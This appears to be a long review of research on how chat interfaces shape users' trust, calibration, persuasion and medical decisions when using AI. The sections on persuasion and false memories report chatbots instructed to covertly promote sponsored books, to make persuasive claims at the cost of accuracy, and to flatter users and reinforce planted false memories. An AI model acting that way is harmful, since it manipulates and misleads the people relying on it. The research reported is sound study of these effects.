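# How the chat interface affects the way people reason with AI

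## What is a chat interface, and how is good reasoning with one measured?

A chat interface is a screen where a user and an AI model take turns writing messages, which are kept in a single scrolling transcript. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can answer almost any typed request in fluent prose. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made the format familiar. It had 100 million active users within two months, according to Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini use much the same layout.

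Developers chose that layout, and they also influence how long the answers are and how sure they sound. Those choices may affect what users understand, how well their confidence tracks the truth, and how much of the thinking they do themselves. Measuring these effects takes care because users see the model's words and the product's presentation of them together, and because "reasoning well" covers several things that do not always improve together.

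### The parts of the screen

*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) describes the standard screen as a scrolling conversation with a box for typing at the bottom and small signs of activity, such as a typing indicator. Most products also stream the reply, showing the text piece by piece as the model produces it. A turn is one user message and the reply to it. Users can type anything into the box, which is a large part of its appeal, but they have to work out what to ask.

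Most chat systems have little memory between turns beyond the conversation itself, so the application sends the whole history to the model again with every new message. Suppose a user asks about a country's GDP in 2021 and realises several messages later that she meant 2022. Her correction is added at the end, but the 2021 figures stay in the history the model uses to write its next answer. Barry and Hines call this build-up of leftover material "context pollution". They report that Gemini lets users edit only their latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude allow edits further back but start a new branch of the conversation and leave the old one unchanged. One participant in *Conversations in Space* (2026), a study of a non-linear alternative to chat, described filling a thread with unnecessary paths until only a restart would help. Another found it hard to keep track of what a long chat had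 already covered.

The reply is normally a single text that combines what the model has learned or looked up, whereas a search engine returns a page of links. Replies vary in length, formatting (headings, bullet points, bold type) and how certain they sound.

One way to tell whether a feature belongs to the interface or the model is to ask whether a developer could change it without changing a word of the reply.

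| Part of the screen | What sets it |
|---|---|
| Free-text box | Interface |
| Alternating turns | Interface, though turn-taking shapes what the user types and so what the model writes |
| Streaming | Interface, within the limits of the model's speed |
| Linear transcript | Interface |
| One synthesised answer | Either: the model writes it, but a product can show several answers or the sources beside it |
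| Formatting | Either |
| Length | Either |
| Tone of confidence | Mostly the model's training; instructions can shift it |

The rows marked "either" cause most of the confusion. Training gives a model habits of length and style, which settings then change. According to OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, users can choose more or less warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists while keeping "the same capabilities". Developers who build on the company's GPT-5 models can separately set verbosity to low, medium or high, and it defaults to medium. Settings like these, which users get unless they change them, are interaction defaults.

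A model's confident tone comes partly from its training. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points to evidence that human raters often prefer confident-sounding answers whether or not they are correct, and that the scoring systems used in training tend to favour certainty over accuracy. An instruction to express doubt can still change the wording of a particular reply. A study of confident phrasing therefore examines the model's style rather than the interface, even when a developer could change that style from a settings page.

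### Holding the words constant

To isolate the effect of the interface, a comparison must keep the content the same. The cleanest recent example comes from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors see two anonymous models' answers side by side and say which is better. From March 2026, the site stored answers to save money. When someone typed a prompt that a model had already answered, a random draw decided whether they saw a fresh answer stream in or a stored one replayed. The median replay took 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer.

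Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, compared 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown all at once. The same text won 57% of those votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also about 7 percentage points more likely to call a text incorrect when it appeared at once. Visitors in this comparison were not all assigned by the same random draw, but the randomised comparison within each prompt gave a similar penalty of about 26 points. Many of the prompts were short and common (the capital of France, for instance), and a vote does not test what anyone learned. Still, these results suggest that the way a text is delivered affects how people judge it.

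Laboratory studies have found effects in the same direction, but smaller. Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, showed 297 people passages of AI writing in five display styles, including slow, fast and backwards. People rated the text highest when it appeared at 600 words a minute, slightly faster than they would normally read. Tan and Yin (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied how long people waited for the first word. People who waited 2 seconds rated the output as less thoughtful than those who waited 9 or 20 seconds.

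Most studies of AI and thinking compare people who have an assistant with people who do not. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), for example, every participant had a set of documents and a box for writing an essay, and most also had a chatbot that answered questions about the documents. Comparing the chatbot groups with one another can show whether early or late access matters, which was the study's purpose. But the group without a chatbot lacked both the model's summaries and the chat format, so any gap between it and the other groups could come from either. A designer can therefore learn very little about whether to change the layout from a result like "people who used AI thought less."

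Even careful experiments can mix the effects of the interface with those of the model. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) compared plain answers with answers accompanied by reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 provides only summaries of that text, so the researchers used a smaller open model, gpt-oss-20b, for the group that saw full traces. They kept only questions on which the two models scored equally. This controls for accuracy but not for how the models write, so the comparison between summaries and full traces is partly a comparison between models.

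### Why the same words can have different effects

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations for their result, but their data cannot distinguish between them. People may give credit for work they can see, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears at a readable pace. The second explanation belongs to a large literature on processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a message. Plain words, large type and high contrast all increase fluency. People tend to treat easy reading as a sign that a statement is true or that they have understood it, but an easily read statement can still be false or misunderstood. Anderl and colleagues measured fluency by asking how comprehensible and clear a text was and how much effort it took to read.

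Social presence is the feeling of dealing with an intelligent being. The concept began in research on communication between people, where, as *Relational intelligence in AI chatbots* explains, it described how psychologically present a channel makes others seem. A reply that appears gradually, as if being typed, can produce some of that feeling even when no person is writing it. This could affect judgement because people generally expect a conversation partner to try to tell the truth, and they may expect the same of a chatbot. An encyclopedia page can be as fluent as a chatbot's answer, but it gives readers much less reason to feel that someone is addressing them.

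### What counts as reasoning well

Understanding is what a user can explain or apply afterwards, preferably without the assistant. Asking people whether they understood is a poor substitute, because fluent text makes them feel they understand more, whether or not they do.

The next group of measures concerns what people do with an answer. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting output that is right. Both are actions, which sets them apart from trust, an attitude. The simplest rates are:

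Overreliance = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers given

Underreliance = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers given

A known weakness of these rates is that they count a user as overreliant if she already believed the wrong answer the assistant gave, even if it had no influence on her. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a procedure that avoids this problem, in which the user answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then answers again. Researchers can then look only at cases where the user's first answer conflicted with the advice, and check whether she switched when only the AI was right and kept her answer when only she was right. But asking for a first answer is itself a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes users think before they can accept advice. Few chat products ask for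 one, so people may reason more carefully in the laboratory than they would at home.

These measures are also hard to apply to chat because, as Ibrahim and colleagues argue, a long conversation often has no single moment when the user accepts the advice. A user may reject a recommendation but keep the argument for it, or adopt the assistant's framing but none of its facts. One way around this is to plant plausible false statements in the assistant's answers and check how far they influence the user's finished work. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, with 77 people who used an assistant to take a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip.

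The same study logged clicks, scrolling, copying and pauses, which gives a partial view of deliberation, meaning weighing reasons and alternatives oneself before settling on an answer. Participants who let through few errors tended to read the task closely at the start and to edit what they pasted. Those who let through many copied whole sections and kept going back to the model. Some of them hesitated, asked a follow-up question and then accepted the false statement. These are correlations, and a pause could be time spent thinking or a break, but the logs give some information about how participants reached their answers, which a final score does not.

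Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, use it both for people's confidence in a model's answers and for the model's own internal confidence; the difference between the two is the calibration gap. To compute the ECE, sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

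ECE = Σ (nₘ ÷ N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, confₘ is the average confidence in the bin, and accₘ is the share of its answers that are right. The best possible ECE is zero. Because the formula uses the absolute value of each gap, the ECE alone doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

ECE also doesn't show whether a person knows which answers to doubt. Someone who gives 80% confidence to every answer from an assistant that is right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero, but their confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The ability to make that distinction is called discernment. A common measure of it is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties usually counting as half.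 A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

All this can apply to users' own work as well as to the assistant's. Metacognitive accuracy is how closely people's estimate of their own performance matches that performance. Fernandes and colleagues measured it by having participants solve ten logic problems with an AI's help and then estimate how many they had got right. Those who saw only the model's answers estimated 7.92 on average but had solved 6.18. The researchers also computed a Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), on which lower is better. The same participants averaged 0.289, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by leaving the confidence slider at 50% every time.

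### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. A user accepts 15 of the 20 wrong answers, so her overreliance is 75%. She rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so her underreliance is 5%. Her average confidence in the answers is 90%, but only 80% of them are right, so she is overconfident in the assistant by 10 percentage points.

That 10-point figure can hide a larger error. Say she was 100% confident in 80 of the answers, of which 66 were right, and 50% confident in the other 20, of which 14 were right. Her average confidence is still 90%, but she was 17.5 points overconfident in the first group and 20 points underconfident in the second. The ECE is therefore 0.8 × 17.5 + 0.2 × 20, or 18 points. Her AUC would be 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

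Now the developer changes the interface, perhaps by adding a prompt for the user to check each answer. The assistant's answers stay the same, but the user accepts 66 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones.

| | Original interface | Changed interface |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 76 | 66 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 15 | 6 |
| Overreliance | 75% | 30% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 17.5% |
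| Correct decisions to accept or reject (of 100) | 81 | 80 |

Her overreliance has fallen by more than half. Her discernment is also much better, with the gap between how often she accepts right and wrong answers growing from 20 to 52.5 percentage points. But she makes one fewer correct decision. Right answers were four times as common as wrong ones, and she now rejects ten more right answers and only nine more wrong ones.

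The loss can be larger if she has to replace each answer she rejects. She now rejects 28 answers instead of 9. If 40% of her replacements are right, she ends up with about 77 correct answers, down from about 80. She matches her earlier total only if about 53% are right. The change may still be worth making where one accepted error does serious harm, as with a drug dose. But judging that requires measuring both the wrong answers people accept and the right answers they reject, and researchers often don't. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported overreliance as a separate measure and only 8 reported underreliance.

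## Do people judge the same content differently when it arrives as a conversation?

Researchers can test the effect of the chat format by showing the same text to some people as a chatbot's reply and to others as something else, then asking each group how far they believe it. Only a few teams have done this. In some of their experiments, people who saw the chat version were modestly worse at telling true from false, while in others the format made no difference. Live conversation differs further from written text because the user can answer back and the model can adapt. The largest experiment on live conversation found that it changed people's opinions more than a written message did, but people in the conversation also spent longer on the subject.

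### Typed out, spoken or on a page

Anderl and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 1,222 people and registered their predictions in advance. Participants saw or heard answers to general-knowledge questions, such as how many people died on the Titanic and what to do if you meet a wolf. Some watched a screen recording of ChatGPT typing out the answers, others a video of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa speaking them, and others read them on a Wikipedia page. The content was the same in all three versions.

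Half of the answers each person received were accurate and half contained planted errors. People could catch some of the errors without outside knowledge, such as the wolf answer's advice to make loud noises so that the wolf would not notice them. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each answer was. The researchers compared discernment, the gap between the ratings of accurate and inaccurate answers. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the format had no effect. Researchers usually treat a p below 0.05 as significant.

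| Comparison | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Typed chat and static page | No significant difference (p = 0.212) | Discernment worse with chat (p = 0.029) |
| Voice and static page | Worse with voice (p < 0.001) | Worse with voice (p = 0.008) |
| Voice and typed chat | Worse with voice (p = 0.02) | No significant difference (p = 0.665) |

The voice assistant did worse than the page both times, which makes sense because a listener can't go back and reread a suspicious sentence. The evidence on typed chat is weaker. The team predicted the chat result before running the second experiment, so it wasn't a chance find among many tests. But it is a single result not far below the usual significance threshold, and another result missed that threshold.

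Anderl and colleagues think that reading helps people catch errors and that a conversational presentation makes this harder. Typed chat involves both, so it should fall between the voice assistant and the page. It roughly did, though it was closer to the page in the first experiment and closer to the voice assistant in the second.

The pattern held in the second experiment for participants who saw versions with no brand, so brand names don't explain it. When asked which kinds of source they trusted, participants rated online encyclopedias highest, yet they gave individual answers more credit when a chatbot or voice assistant supplied them. So people who say they don't trust chatbots may still believe what a chatbot tells them.

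The researchers' main proposed explanation for this effect was social presence. In the first experiment, it averaged 3.72 on a seven-point scale among people who watched the chatbot type, compared with 2.49 among readers of the static page. In the second, the averages were 3.53 and 2.56. People who reported more social presence also rated the information as more credible. Multiplying the format's effect on social presence by the link between social presence and credibility gives an estimate of how much of the format's effect occurs through social presence. This estimate was positive in both experiments.

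That is suggestive but far from proof. The researchers did not vary social presence separately, and measured it only after people had finished rating the answers. Their analysis also predicts how much people believed overall, but the worrying finding concerns how well they told accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Adding social presence and the other proposed explanations to the model barely changed the direct effect of format, perhaps because some of them had opposing effects.

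Processing fluency looks like a poor explanation for the chat result in particular. People found the typed answers and the static page about equally easy to follow (5.95 and 5.97 out of 7 in the first experiment), and found speech harder. They also didn't report putting less mental effort into the chat version. The researchers suggest direct tests, such as reminding people who read the static page that humans wrote it, which should increase social presence without changing the layout.

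*Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a small study with live systems, found different results for voice. Its 16 participants looked up answers to health questions through a text chat, a smart speaker and a home-made robot, all connected to OpenAI's GPT-4, and could ask follow-up questions. They trusted information from the text chat more than information from the robot, but trust in the text chat and the speaker did not differ significantly. In interviews, several said they liked being able to go back over written text. The researchers planted no errors, so the study measured trust but not people's ability to tell accurate information from inaccurate. With only 16 participants, it could also have missed real differences between the interfaces.

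### False health claims in three formats

A more recent experiment, *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), found a clearer effect for text alone. In it, 405 people read four short health texts in Polish, and each person saw all four as online articles, as conversations with ChatGPT or as posts on a discussion forum. A fact-checking service had judged two of the claims true: that warm foot baths can help bring down a fever, and that vitamin C doesn't prevent infections. It had judged the other two texts false; one promoted urine therapy, and the other said that 80% of patients with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated credibility from 1 to 5.

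| Format | True claims | False claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| Chatbot reply | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The gap between ratings of true and false claims was about half as large for the chatbot as for the article, and smaller still for the forum. Almost all of this narrowing came from the false claims, as ratings of the true ones hardly varied with format (p = 0.514). The chatbot layout left readers less sure that the false claims were wrong, but it didn't persuade the average reader that urine therapy works, since 2.56 is still below the midpoint of the scale.

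The forum result suggests that the cause isn't specific to AI, since people gave the false claims even more credit there with no chatbot involved. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero think the conversational form may be responsible in both cases. But the formats also differed in other ways, any of which could have affected the ratings. The forum mock-up had voting buttons and a username that hinted at health expertise, the article had a photograph and sharing buttons, and the chatbot reply had no images. The experiment also had no plain-text version, so it can't show whether the chat layout made people less critical or the article layout made them more critical.

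The sample and materials were narrow too. Four in five participants were women, most recruits came through a university, and the study used only two claims of each kind. The evidence for one of the "true" claims, about foot baths, is limited. The researchers also excluded 49 people who misremembered which format they had seen. This was a sensible attention check, but excluding people after random assignment may have left the three groups less than fully comparable.

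Experience with chatbots did not seem to protect people from believing false claims. Among those who saw the chatbot version, how often they used language models was almost uncorrelated with how credible they found the claims (r = −0.06). Frequent users may even be more tolerant of errors. *Personality over Precision* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2025) found, in a survey of 173 Americans, that daily ChatGPT users were more willing than people who relied mainly on Google to put up with misleading information for the sake of a conversational tool.

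### When the text contains no errors

The main null result comes from *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023), in which 606 people were shown still images of four short texts, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate. The texts were laid out like ChatGPT, like Wikipedia or as plain text. The layout had no detectable effect on how competent (p = 0.998) or trustworthy (p = 0.853) people found the text. Reading time and comprehension mistakes didn't differ either, although the questions were easy enough that most people got them all right.

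Huschens and colleagues also varied the source of the text, giving each participant two passages from Wikipedia and two that ChatGPT had written on the same kinds of topic. The interface made no difference in this experiment, but the source did. People read ChatGPT's passages faster and found them clearer and more engaging, though no more competent or trustworthy.

The researchers had checked ChatGPT's texts and found no major mistakes, so participants had none to miss. Format may matter only when content is false, which would reconcile this null result with the health study. A reader has little reason to doubt an accurate paragraph about Canada, so a layout that discourages doubt would have no effect. The typical trustworthiness rating was also 4.25 out of 5 in all three layouts, which left little room for ratings to rise. High ratings can't fully explain the null result, though, because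 the true health claims averaged only 3.15 and format didn't change those ratings either.

A German experiment doesn't fit this account. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues gave 1,059 people accurate information about nanoparticles in sunscreen, attributed to either a chatbot or a human scientist. Half of the participants saw the text appear gradually as a chat, with typing indicators, and the rest saw it all at once under headings. The researchers expected the gradual version to seem less objective because it would make the source seem more human and so more open to bias. Participants instead rated it as more objective, and found the source more trustworthy and the information more credible.

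The advantage of the gradual version was similar for the scientist and the chatbot. The scientist did better overall, scoring 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness against the chatbot's 5.11. People were fairly sceptical of the AI as a source but still gave it more credit when its answer arrived as a chat. The static version had headings and the chat did not, so the difference can't be attributed to timing alone. However, Chen and colleagues' streaming results from the French voting site show an effect in the same direction.

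Setting the four experiments side by side shows where the disagreement lies.

| Experiment | How the chat text appeared | Effect on true content | Effect on false content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huschens and colleagues | Still image | None found | Not tested |
| Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero | Still image | None found | More credible than as an article |
| Greussing and colleagues | Gradually | More credible than static text | Not tested |
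| Anderl and colleagues | Typed out on video | True–false gap narrower than on a static page in one of two experiments | (see left) |

The two experiments with still images are consistent with the idea that format matters only for false content. When the text is animated, accurate content also seems to benefit from the chat format. A chat layout may make people slower to reject a doubtful claim, and watching an answer appear may make its content somewhat more credible, true or false. None of these experiments tests that explanation properly. Anderl and colleagues varied both accuracy and format, but compared an animated chat with a still encyclopedia page, so motion and layout changed together. A better test would show true and false answers in the same chat window, typed out for some people and already complete for others.

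If a chat format makes every answer more credible by the same amount, users become more trusting but can still tell good answers from bad ones. Some of that extra trust would even be useful with an assistant that is usually right, because people would reject fewer correct answers. But if the format makes only false answers more credible, it reduces the difference in credibility that people rely on to decide what to check.

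In all four experiments people looked at somebody else's exchange. They had not asked the question, probably didn't need the answer and could not ask follow-up questions. Anderl and colleagues expect the effect to be stronger in real use, because social presence should grow when people take part themselves. That is plausible, but real users can also ask the chatbot where a figure came from or notice that it contradicts an earlier answer, which might weaken the effect. The experiments also covered few topics: six in Anderl and colleagues' first experiment, four in their second and in the Polish and Huschens studies, and one in Greussing and colleagues'. We don't know how people would respond to a long answer about their own tax return.

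### Does talking persuade more than reading?

In experiments on persuasion, people do take part in the conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models, most of which were told to persuade them of a particular position. Participants reported their views on a 100-point scale before and after. In two of the three studies, some people instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model.

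Conversations with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points further than the written message did, an advantage of 41%. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. These figures imply that the messages moved people by about 7 points and the conversations by a little over 10. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the shift from talking to GPT-4o remained.

The comparison held the model constant, but not how much people read or how long they spent. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, while a 200-word message takes about a minute to read. Information mattered throughout these experiments. The most effective instruction told the model to focus on facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. At that rate, the whole 2.94-point advantage would require about ten extra claims. Conversations across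 the three studies averaged only 5.6 claims, so the number of claims may explain only part of the advantage. This estimate is rough because GPT-4o's conversations may well have contained more claims than average.

Conversation without evidence doesn't seem to change people's minds much. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes work in which chatbots argued people out of conspiracy theories by offering facts that addressed each person's own reasons. It reports that the effect disappeared when researchers told the chatbot to persuade without presenting counterevidence. Conversation may help mainly by revealing which facts a person needs to hear.

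Having to put a belief into words could also help explain the advantage of conversation. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of the same conspiracy-belief conversations, notes that doing so can prompt reflection or expose gaps in a person's understanding. Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone, including those who would only read a message, to explain their view before the experiment began. That first explanation can't account for that advantage, but the arguing that followed might.

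Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but accuracy fell when the researchers pushed the models to be more persuasive. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since telling another model to make facts up produced more inaccuracies but no significant gain in persuasion. These comparisons are all between conversations, so they show how instructing a model to persuade affects its accuracy, but not whether a model is less accurate in chat than when writing a single message.

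Smaller studies have not found the advantage. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no questions about public policy, such as whether to tax fatty foods. Some then discussed the questions with a GPT-4 bot on the messaging app Telegram, and others read paragraphs that a similar bot had written. People changed 19.2% of their answers after the live chat and 18.4% after reading. Havin and Kleinman interpreted this as evidence of no difference, but with 50 people in each group the estimates are very imprecise. A yes-or-no question also can't detect a shift of three points on a scale of 100, and the study counted any changed answer, whether or not it moved towards the bot's position.

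Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their result contrasts sharply with earlier work, citing a smaller study by Argyle (2025) that used AI to test theories of political persuasion. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, also reports research in which long conversations with bots worked no better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding carries more weight because their sample was much larger, and a small study would probably miss a three-point difference.

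A shopping experiment most clearly separates the effect of the chat interface from the effect of the model's instructions. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked one in five e-books as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. On an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one. In a chat that put sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did, which was not a significant increase. The figure rose to 61.2% when the model in the same chat was instructed to promote those books.

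Fewer than a quarter of the people in that last group noticed any bias. In a further group, a warning and a visible "Sponsored" label reduced the share choosing a sponsored book only to 55.5%, again not a significant change. Telling the model to sell made much more difference than replacing search with chat, which had little effect on its own. The experiment did not test whether chat made the selling more effective, because no group saw the same sales talk on a static page.

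### False memories after an interview with a chatbot

Memories of a video can be marked right or wrong, unlike most political opinions, where being persuaded isn't necessarily a mistake. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent security recording of an armed robbery and then questioned most of them about it. Five of the 25 questions were misleading. One asked about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

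One group answered the questions on an online form. Another got the same questions from a scripted chatbot that moved on after each answer, and a third got them from a chatbot running on a language model. A control group went straight to the memory test. Each participant could show up to five false memories on the test, one for each misleading question.

| Condition | False memories straight afterwards | One week later |
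|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Language-model chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The language-model chatbot produced significantly more false memories than either the form or the scripted chatbot. A week later, the rate of false memories had barely changed among people who had used the language-model chatbot, but it had risen in the control group. The difference between these two groups therefore fell from about 26 percentage points to 16. People who had used the language-model chatbot were still more confident in their false memories than people in the control group.

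These results are weaker evidence about chat than they first appear, because the researchers had instructed the language-model chatbot to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. When someone accepted that there had been a camera by the car, the chatbot told them they were correct, added that the footage had probably captured the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces, and praised their attention to detail. People in this group therefore saw the false information again, in more detail and accompanied by praise.

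The scripted chatbot is the better test of the interface, because it asked the same questions as the form and gave no such feedback. People who used it had a rate of false memories about five percentage points higher than those who used the form. That difference is well within chance (p = 0.594), but with only around 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The researchers would have needed to add a form that printed the same praise and invented detail after each answer to find out whether the flattery works without a chatbot.

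## What information is lost when a problem is discussed turn by turn?

People who ask a chatbot about their own problem can lose information when they decide which details to type, and again when they decide which parts of the reply to use. In a large British study of medical advice, the models nearly always named a relevant condition when they read the whole case, but most people who discussed the same case with them did not. Models also tend to do worse when they receive a task in pieces than when they receive it in one message. It is less clear how much of either loss comes from the chat format.

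### A correct suggestion that rarely reached the final answer

In a 2026 poll cited in *CARE-Bench* (2026), 32% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten medical scenarios to treat as their own. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose among five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering, and an answer counted as correct if it named any of them.

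The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went directly to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios without any user involved.

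| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, at some point in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User, in the final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when it was given the full scenario. At least another 31 points were lost between the conversation and the user's final answer. Even if every correct final answer came from the chatbot, users left out the relevant condition in nearly half of the conversations where GPT-4o had mentioned one.

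The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if a third of chatbot users had named one, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right thing to do. About 43% of their choices were right, compared with 64.7% for GPT-4o alone.

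People who used GPT-4o don't seem to have noticed that it wasn't helping. They were about as confident as the control group in judging how urgent the case was, and more willing to recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions.

### What users left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each pairing of a model with a scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about a third to 70%.

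One person given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came, all of which can point to gallstones. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss.

A single detail could change the advice. Two people with the headache scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. A sudden onset suggests bleeding around the brain. But the other symptoms also fit meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this case, so telling the second person to lie down was dangerous even given the symptoms they had reported.

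Doctors learn to ask about such details because patients often don't know which ones matter. An empty text box doesn't show which details to include, so the user has to guess unless the model asks.

### What users did not pick out

The models named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' lists. Participants named an average of 1.33 in their final answers, of which 38.7% were on the lists. They would have done almost as well by picking from the models' suggestions at random.

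Some of the models' mistakes made it harder to pick out the right suggestion. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the model based its reply on one incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". One reply recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number, which would be of little use to someone in Britain. Users sometimes recovered from errors. One person with a kidney-stone scenario corrected a model that had misread the symptoms and then reached the right answer.

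### Why the usual tests missed the problem

Bean and colleagues checked whether a standard medical benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

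A medical exam question already contains the relevant facts, chosen by someone who knows the answer. In a real consultation, someone first has to turn a worried person's account into a case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this untested step the "preformulation gap". A model can be excellent at solving cases but bad at helping a patient produce one.

Simulated patients did not behave like real users, even though they also held a conversation. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use everyday language and short messages. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did. They were also unrealistically consistent. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. How well they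 identified conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to how well people did.

Still, 60.7% is well below the 94.9% that the models averaged when they read the scenarios directly. Something was lost even when a language model with the full case played the patient, so human forgetfulness or inattention can't be the whole explanation.

### Did the chat format cause the losses?

The study can't isolate the effect of the chat format, because everyone who used a model used it through the same kind of chat window. Comparing them with the control group doesn't help, since that group had neither the model nor the chat format. A direct test would give people the same model through two interfaces, perhaps an open text box and a form with fields for when the pain began, where it is and how bad it is.

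Symptomate, a public symptom checker, has let visitors choose between a structured questionnaire and a conversation with a language model. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* compares 116,890 of its sessions. But because visitors picked the format themselves, any difference may reflect who prefers to chat.

The questions, as well as the amount of information, may have differed between models working alone and models working with users. When the models worked alone, the researchers asked them directly to name the relevant conditions. A participant might only have asked whether to see a doctor, and a good reply to that question need not mention gallstones. Part of the fall from 94.7% to 65.7% could therefore come from what people asked. That would still be a problem with the interaction, but a chat window could easily address it by giving users better guidance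 on what to ask.

Role-playing may have made the losses look larger or smaller than they would be for real patients. Participants were not in pain or frightened, so they had less reason to be thorough. But they had a clear written account of their symptoms that they could have copied into the chat, whereas real patients have to notice and describe their symptoms unaided.

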